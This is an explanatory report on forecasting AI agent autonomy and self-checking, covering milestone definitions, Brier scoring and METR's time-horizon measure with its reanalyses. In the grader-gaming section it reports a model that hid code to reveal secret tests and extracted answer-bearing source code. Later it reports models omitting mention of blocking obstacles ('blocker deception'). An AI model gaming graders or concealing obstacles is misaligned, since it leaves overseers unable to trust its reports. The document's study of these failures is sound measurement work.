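# Forecasting Progress in Autonomous and Self-Checking AI Over Two to Ten Years

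## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will gain particular abilities or have particular effects, and how likely each outcome is. Survey researchers, AI companies, investors, government advisers and online prediction platforms all make such forecasts. Much of the current work concerns AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a large language model, that take many steps toward a goal on their own, such as reading files, writing code and running it. How far people can rely on an agent depends largely on its autonomy and its ability to check itself. Autonomy is the ability to finish a whole task without human help. Self-checking is the ability to tell whether one's own work is right, and to find and fix errors, without being given the correct answer.

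### Autonomy and self-checking

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a program that merges two customer lists and removes the duplicates. If the owner also supplies 200 tests, each a pair of lists with the correct merged result, the agent can write a program, run the tests and revise the program until they all pass. This takes programming skill and persistence, but very little judgement about correctness, because the tests check the program's output.

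Without the tests, the agent can still write a program that runs without crashing and produces a plausible list. But it has to think of the difficult cases, such as whether "J. Smith, 12 Elm St" and "John Smith, 12 Elm Street" are the same customer, or whether a father and son with the same name and address should count as one customer or two. It also has to work out what the owner would want and notice if the program gets a case wrong. If the agent delivers the program unaided and reports success, but the program has silently deleted forty real customers, the agent has shown autonomy and failed at self-checking.

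With the tests, the job was a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a computer can check easily and automatically. Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether they cover only such tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety group Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take a person years or even decades. The forecast covered only tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. Even for those, it put the length of task that agents could complete with 90% reliability closer to hours or days than to months. Quoting the forecast without these qualifiers makes it look like a claim about autonomy in general.

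Forecasters have a common measure of autonomy called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system can complete with a stated probability. They have no equivalent for self-checking, so a forecast of AI that "does the whole job itself" can rest on evidence that includes little about whether the AI would detect that the job had gone wrong.

### Test scores, milestones and effects in the world

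A forecast can aim at a score on a test, at a capability milestone, or at an effect in the world.

Test scores are the easiest forecasting target to check, but they also become outdated the fastest. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. A test that works well as a target for next year can therefore be useless for 2031. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores.

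A capability milestone is a threshold of ability that does not depend on any one test. Two of the most discussed come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes one of them, the Automated Coder, as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition. An AI is an Automated Coder if, using up to 5% of a present-day company's computing power and working without human coders, it would make coding go as fast as human coders would without any AI.

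The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone because it also requires what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Such a system could automate AI research completely. Under the exact definition, it must also qualify as an Automated Coder. Using only 1% of the company's computing power, it must match the taste of a research staff whose members are all as skilled as the best one.

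Unlike either milestone, high-level machine intelligence requires a robot that can wire a house. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and told the researchers they surveyed to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

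The term has been defined in two ways. An earlier survey used it for a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) deliberately replaced that definition with a stricter one, a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet Sarma and colleagues give the looser definition in their list of terms and, when describing surveys, attach it to answers that respondents gave to the strict one. The dates when machines meet the two definitions could easily be decades apart. Even small changes of wording matter. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116 instead of 2047.

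Definitions matter even more for milestones that seem close. Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, warned in 2026 that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. Cotra separates three thresholds by asking what happens to a field's output when the people leave:

- *Adequacy*: the machines can make some progress alone, however slow and clumsy.
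- *Parity*: losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the people left.

For AI research, Cotra guessed that adequacy would come within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Someone with this view could therefore honestly answer "about two years" or "about five" when asked when AI will do AI research by itself, depending on which milestone they have in mind. On this scale, the Automated Coder is a parity milestone for coding. A company that reached it might well keep all its engineers, since people and AI together could still outdo AI alone.

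Effects in the world, such as revenue, productivity and jobs, usually depend not only on a system's ability but also on customers buying it and firms reorganising around it. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also caution that software spreads much faster, citing ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

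A hypothetical example shows how the same evidence leads to different dates. On a test of 100 software jobs, the best agent completed 20 at the end of 2024, 40 a year later and 60 at the end of 2026. Three forecasters accept these numbers and agree that the score will keep rising by 20 jobs a year. Ana forecasts that an agent will complete 80 jobs at the end of 2027. Ben is forecasting the arrival of the Automated Coder. Ben thinks the test leaves out vague instructions and finding one's own mistakes, so he allows three more years for those and says 2030. Chloe is forecasting when software firms will employ a quarter fewer programmers than in 2026. She adds five years to Ben's date for contracts, caution and reorganisation, and says 2035. The eight years between Ana's date and Chloe's come entirely from assumptions about how the test score relates to automated coding and employment.

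(Effects need not come last, either. Customers pay for partial help, so sales of agents could double long before any agent reaches Ben's milestone.)

Real forecasts also depend on an assumption about which measured result corresponds to the forecast event, and forecasters revise that assumption. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut an estimate of the time horizon, at 80% reliability, that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had been impressive. That change makes the forecast date earlier even if the measured trend stays the same. Later that year, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

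### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast needs a stated probability, a deadline, and a resolution rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as yes and who or what decides. The claim "AI will soon program as well as an expert" can never be proved wrong because it has none of these.

The resolution rule is usually the hard part, even for a quantity that seems as well defined as a company's sales. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is recent sales projected over a full year, was $70 billion. On October 8 the figure was $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The gap came from a difference in accounting, not a collapse in sales. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, OpenAI's rival Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the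 provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

Suppose a forecasting question that summer had asked whether OpenAI's annualized revenue would exceed $60 billion by the end of September. It would resolve yes under one accounting method and no under the other, and neither is necessarily wrong, as an accounting professor explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). No standard correction would convert one method's figures to the other's, because the restatement added 40% to OpenAI's figure, while the opposite change would take only about 6–10% off Anthropic's, according to a source of Axios. The resolution rule therefore has to specify the accounting method, the source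 and the date before anyone gives a probability.

Milestones are harder to score because they often depend on an experiment that nobody will run. No company will dismiss its engineers to find out whether it has an Automated Coder. Similarly, Planned Obsolescence argues that when AI first reaches adequacy, meaning it can just barely carry on research alone, no one will bother to hand the research over, so the moment may pass unnoticed. A question writer can substitute something observable, but Sarma and colleagues argue that the concrete criteria on prediction platforms narrow the target, and that this probably makes the platforms' dates for human-level AI too early.

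A forecast also needs to state its conditions. In 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for events such as a government slowdown. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast is legitimate, but a missed date will no longer count against the forecaster if governments slow AI down.

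### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because an event with a 70% chance should still fail to happen about three times in ten.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. If five of ten questions resolve yes, a forecaster who said 50% for every question is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell which five those would be. A second forecaster who said 90% for those five and 10% for the rest was slightly underconfident but far more useful, and a good score has to reward that.

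Weather forecasters met this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify their forecasts, in large part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries Brier's name is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For $n$ forecasts, take the average:

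$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $x_i$ is the outcome. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a 70% forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ and a 10% forecast scores $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$, nine times as high.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
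| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

In the ten-question case, the forecaster who always said 50% averages 0.25 and the bolder one 0.01.

Squaring the difference discourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they announce 70%, and about 0.27 if they announce 95% to sound decisive.

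Lowering a forecast's probability worsens its score if the event happens and improves it if the event does not. In the 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered it to 60%. If the milestone arrives in time, the model will score 0.09 and Halstead 0.16. If it does not, the model will score 0.49 and Halstead 0.36. Halstead's forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is below 65%.

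### Deep uncertainty, and why two to ten years is hard

Unlike dice players, AI forecasters often do not know the odds. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, an association of researchers and practitioners in this field, uses nearly the same definition and adds that decisions under deep uncertainty often unfold over time while the system itself responds.

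Forecasters disagree about how to model AI progress. Some expect time horizons to grow exponentially and others expect faster-than-exponential growth, and the AI Futures Project says this difference can lead to vastly different predictions. Forecasters also disagree about probabilities. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Even if a government official and a venture capitalist accept the same forecast, they may weigh security against innovation differently.

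Progress over two to ten years is especially hard to forecast because the period spans several generations of models. Four leading companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, and each model briefly led the rankings. A forecast for 2031 is therefore about systems that do not exist yet and that companies may build using methods no one has tried.

Practice does not help much either, because results come in slowly. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain each morning collects 365 scores a year. Someone who makes a five-year AI forecast in December 2026 gets the first score in December 2031, and a ten-year forecast that falls due today was made in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to establish anyone's calibration. Asking more questions at once helps less than it seems to, because many of the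 answers depend on the same few trends. For example, fifty forecasts can fail together if progress in coding agents stalls, so scoring them all would test little more than one belief.

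## The time-horizon measure of autonomy

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to express what AI agents can do in a familiar unit. Most people have some idea of how much a skilled person can do in two hours, but a score of 60% on a coding test means little to someone who has never seen the test. A 50% horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's methods and results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

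### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The quickest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), most come from HCAST, a set of 189 tasks in 78 families of related problems. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer, so all of them are verifiable. Each must also be one coherent piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

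METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task usually gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

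To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. The resulting agent makes six independent attempts at each task. Reviewers then check the attempts for reward hacking, in which the agent earns a passing score without doing the task as intended.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

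$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ is the agent's predicted chance of success. The left side is the log odds of success. The number $\alpha$ reflects the agent's overall ability, and $\beta$ is how much the log odds fall each time $t$ doubles. METR weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

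At the 50% point the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so $\log_2 h_{50} = \alpha/\beta$. For any other success rate $q$, the horizon is

$$h_q = h_{50}\times 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

METR estimates a time horizon for each model and plots the horizons against the models' release dates. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

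### A worked example: GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is well behind today's best models, but METR's results for it are a convenient example. METR found a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and $\ln 4$ is about 1.39. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes $\log_2(137/25) \approx 2.45$ doublings. The slope is therefore $\beta \approx 1.39/2.45 \approx 0.57$ per doubling, so each doubling of task length divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 26% chance at an eight-hour task.

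Many employers would want a success rate closer to 99% before they stopped checking the work. The natural logarithm of 99-to-one odds is about 4.60, so the task length at 99% is $4.60/0.57 \approx 8.1$ halvings below the length at 50%. Halving 137 minutes that many times leaves about half a minute.

That last figure is an extrapolation that assumes the slope between 25 and 137 minutes stays the same down to 30 seconds. Even the 80% figure is partly a product of the formula, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks. The improvement can flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon even though the model has become no worse at anything. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish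 between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. For example, if the scoring program wrongly failed two short tasks in every hundred, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. METR does expect the true horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the ones it measures. The half-minute figure is therefore best read as a sign of how far the horizon for reliable work falls short of the 50% horizon, not as a measurement of GPT-5's performance.

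A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even when that length is its 50% horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

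This limits the value of trying again. Two independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the mixed tasks, the figure is only about 58%. Trying again also helps only if someone can recognise which attempt worked.

### Versions of the measure

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) first reported that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicted whether a model could do it, and that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

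In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, many of them because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to game. It also moved the tests to different software. For the whole period since 2019 the doubling time stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. For recent years it became noticeably shorter:

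| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

(The ranges in brackets here and below are 95% confidence intervals.)

Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's score rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while a version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The trend line became steeper because older models scored lower and newer ones higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the two versions of the task suite share 155 tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against treating them as independent replications.

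In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026) and had less effect on older ones.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

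The estimates of seven months, then four, then 3.6 cover different periods and different tasks, so they do not show steady acceleration. The latest figure is about 110 days, which falls within the 104–158 day interval around METR's previous estimate of 129 days for models since 2023. It is therefore not evidence on its own that progress sped up during 2026.

### The latest values

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

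| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

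In the November update, Faisal goes further and reports, citing the technology publication The Information, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

The 80% horizons in the right-hand column matter more for deciding how much work to hand over without review, and they are about four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons. The two columns can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50%, but a shorter one at 80%. If the same curves held to 99%, Gemini's horizon would be about three minutes and Opus's about 20 seconds. The intervals are too wide to be confident that the ranking reverses, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust any 99% figure extrapolated from two points on a curve.

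### Too few long tasks

The upper limits in the table are sometimes several times the estimate because of how the method works. A model's 50% point is easiest to locate when the collection has plenty of tasks that the model usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. Once a model completes nearly everything, the estimate of that point depends on a handful of the longest tasks.

Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, lowering the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only five tasks in the collection take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, and METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated.

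The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. METR timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31, and the rest have estimated times, which can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of its writer's task and 10 hours for the hard version. The November collection covers long tasks much more extensively, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are also estimates.

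Timing people does not remove the problem, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose one person solves a task in three hours and three others give up after eight. The task is recorded as three hours long, although most professionals would have needed much more time. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because METR's professionals start each task without prior context, and METR thinks they probably take longer than someone who does equivalent work every day. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

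As the collection runs out of hard tasks, METR has had to rely on other evidence. In September 2026 it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, at verifiable tasks. METR (2026) based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is less transparent than 228 tasks and a published formula. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

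### When the model games the grader

METR ran into a worse problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model gamed the grader more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

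| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit in the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

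The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, is the most sensible of the three for measuring autonomy, since an employer who asks for a working program has no use for one that only passes the tests. But it could understate the model's ability, because an agent that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly, and the data don't show how often that is true. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes measures how well the model obtains passing scores rather than how well it does the tasks.

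METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best models of the time. It based this on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable way to judge the risk from one model, but the result cannot be used as a new point on the trend line because it was partly based on that trend.

The problem affects more than one model. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR reviews suspicious attempts before it publishes a time horizon, but its estimates for the longest tasks depend on reviewers catching every illegitimate success.

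### Checking the curve and the human times

Two reanalyses from late 2026 test different parts of the method. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, as METR's formula requires. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, asked what happens if the human times are wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$, the same for every model, that could bend wherever the data required:

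$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$. A more elaborate version also gave each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length could be unequally hard. To compare the methods, they split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, some based on the Brier score. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12, although the differences for most individual AI models were too small to distinguish from chance.

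The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task in METR's collection that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

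This changes the results for models from the GPT-4 era more than for current ones. The improvement in fit came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress even where the horizons it gives in minutes are misleading.

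They are more worried about longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond a day of human work. If it levels off again between, say, one week and three, a modest improvement could triple horizons, while a steep rise could make real progress look like a stall. METR will need to check for this now that its tasks are so much longer.

ErnestScribbler, writing on the forum LessWrong in November, left the curve alone and examined the human times. METR treats each one as exact, even when it comes from a few people or from an estimate. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

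- Their confidence intervals became 14% wider.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

With an error of that last kind, Claude Opus 4.6's true time horizon, estimated at 12 hours, could be between about 5 and 28 hours, before allowing for other uncertainty.

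If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every model's time horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the doubling time stays the same. On the chart, the whole line moves up but its slope doesn't change. The slope could change only if the factor varied with the length of the task.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not rule out this error because METR has not released the necessary data. Suppose the best measured horizon rises from 1 to 16 hours, which is four doublings, but the 16-hour tasks would take a typical professional 32 hours. The horizon has then doubled five times in that period, so the true doubling time is 20% shorter than the measured one. METR's doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, but it can't be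 fully trusted until METR releases the data.

### From test tasks to ordinary software work

All of this concerns how well METR measures success on its own tasks. The evidence on whether the results apply to everyday work is less favourable, even within software.

METR tested this with SWE-bench, a popular benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source programs and automated tests check the fixes. METR gave maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, fixes that had passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that they rejected half, citing poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions. For example, a fix can pass every test but copy the same 50 lines into four places, so the next programmer has to make any correction in all four.

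Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on half of all two-hour tasks and maintainers accept half of the passing code. Only a quarter of its attempts are then usable, so its 50% horizon for usable code is shorter than two hours. How much shorter depends on whether maintainers are equally strict about short fixes. If they rejected half of all passing code regardless of task length, the agent would have no 50% horizon for usable code, because even if all its code passed the tests, only half would be usable. The comparison is a little unfair to agents, since maintainers also reject code written by people.

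METR found the same weakness in its own work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR says their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result, not just whether it passes automated checks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

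The largest gap between METR-style horizons and real-work horizons appears in data that OpenAI and Google released in November 2026 on their models' performance on tasks from their own employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR-style horizons at 80% reliability. By Naam's calculation, the real-work horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for matching models were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

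These ratios are uncertain. METR had not measured the models in question, so Naam used horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The ratios also depend heavily on which horizon is used. With the 26.7 hours estimated for the best model available on September 1, the OpenAI ratio rises from 33 to 133. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Still, only very large errors could close a thirtyfold gap, and evidence from maintainers and Epoch AI points in the same direction. The 80% horizon from METR's tasks is a poor guide to how much ordinary work a company can safely hand over to AI.

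### Horizons in other fields

METR has also estimated horizons in fields outside software, where it reports similar exponential trends but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model that can do a day's work in one field might manage only a few minutes' worth in another.

A critic of METR's chart argued in Transformer, an AI publication, that these similar trends are not independent evidence. Many of the human completion times in other fields are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of these benchmarks. These shared errors could produce the same trend in many different fields.

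The measure hardly makes sense for some kinds of work, because the length of a task poorly predicts whether an AI can do it. METR found a low correlation between the two for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A model's horizon on such work can double without the model becoming much more useful.

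Mathematics fits the method better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to an online collection of mathematical programming problems and compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time grows. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. But the results depend on who the human solvers are and which problems are included, so the study treats them as summaries of performance on that benchmark, not as fixed properties of the models.

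Work that involves operating a computer through its ordinary windows and menus is much harder for current agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorted 108 such tasks by how long two annotators thought they would take a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, fully completed the following shares:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% |
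| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% |

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, as they do in METR's data. But GPT-5.5 does not reach 50% even on the shortest group of tasks, so any 50% horizon it has on this kind of work is probably well under 45 minutes. Models released months earlier had horizons of several hours on METR's software tasks.

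## Measuring whether AI can check its own work

A time horizon measures how often an agent's finished work passes a check that someone else wrote, not whether the agent can tell its good work from its bad work. Suppose two agents each succeed on half of all four-hour tasks, but the first flags nearly every failure and the second always reports success. METR would give both a 50% horizon of four hours. An employer could concentrate on reviewing the flagged half of the first agent's work but would have to review everything from the second.

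### Tools, judgement and honest reporting

Discussions of self-checking often run together three abilities. The shop owner's customer list helps to separate them:

- *Checking with an outside tool.* The agent runs its program on a set of tests and reads which ones fail.
- *Checking by judgement.* No test covers the father and son who share a name and address, so the agent has to reread the merged list and suspect a mistake.
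- *Honest reporting.* The agent can't get the last three tests to pass, and it tells the owner so.

An agent that writes its own tests needs judgement as well as the tool. If it mistakes the father and son for one customer, it may write a test that requires the program to merge them, and the program will pass.

Lean, one of the strictest outside tools, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs in enough detail for a small program to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows as stated, whether or not the author understood it. Someone still has to judge whether the stated theorem is the one that was needed.

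An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. GPT-5.6 Sol, which gamed METR's graders, was clearly skilled with tools. OpenAI's newer models show a problem with reporting. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this kind of failure "blocker deception". A missing file is easy to notice, so better error detection alone would probably not fix these omissions. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

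### Why automatic rewards favour tools

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. On programming tasks, an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again will pass more often than one that submits its first draft. Training therefore strengthens the habit of checking with tools, even if nobody rewards checking directly.

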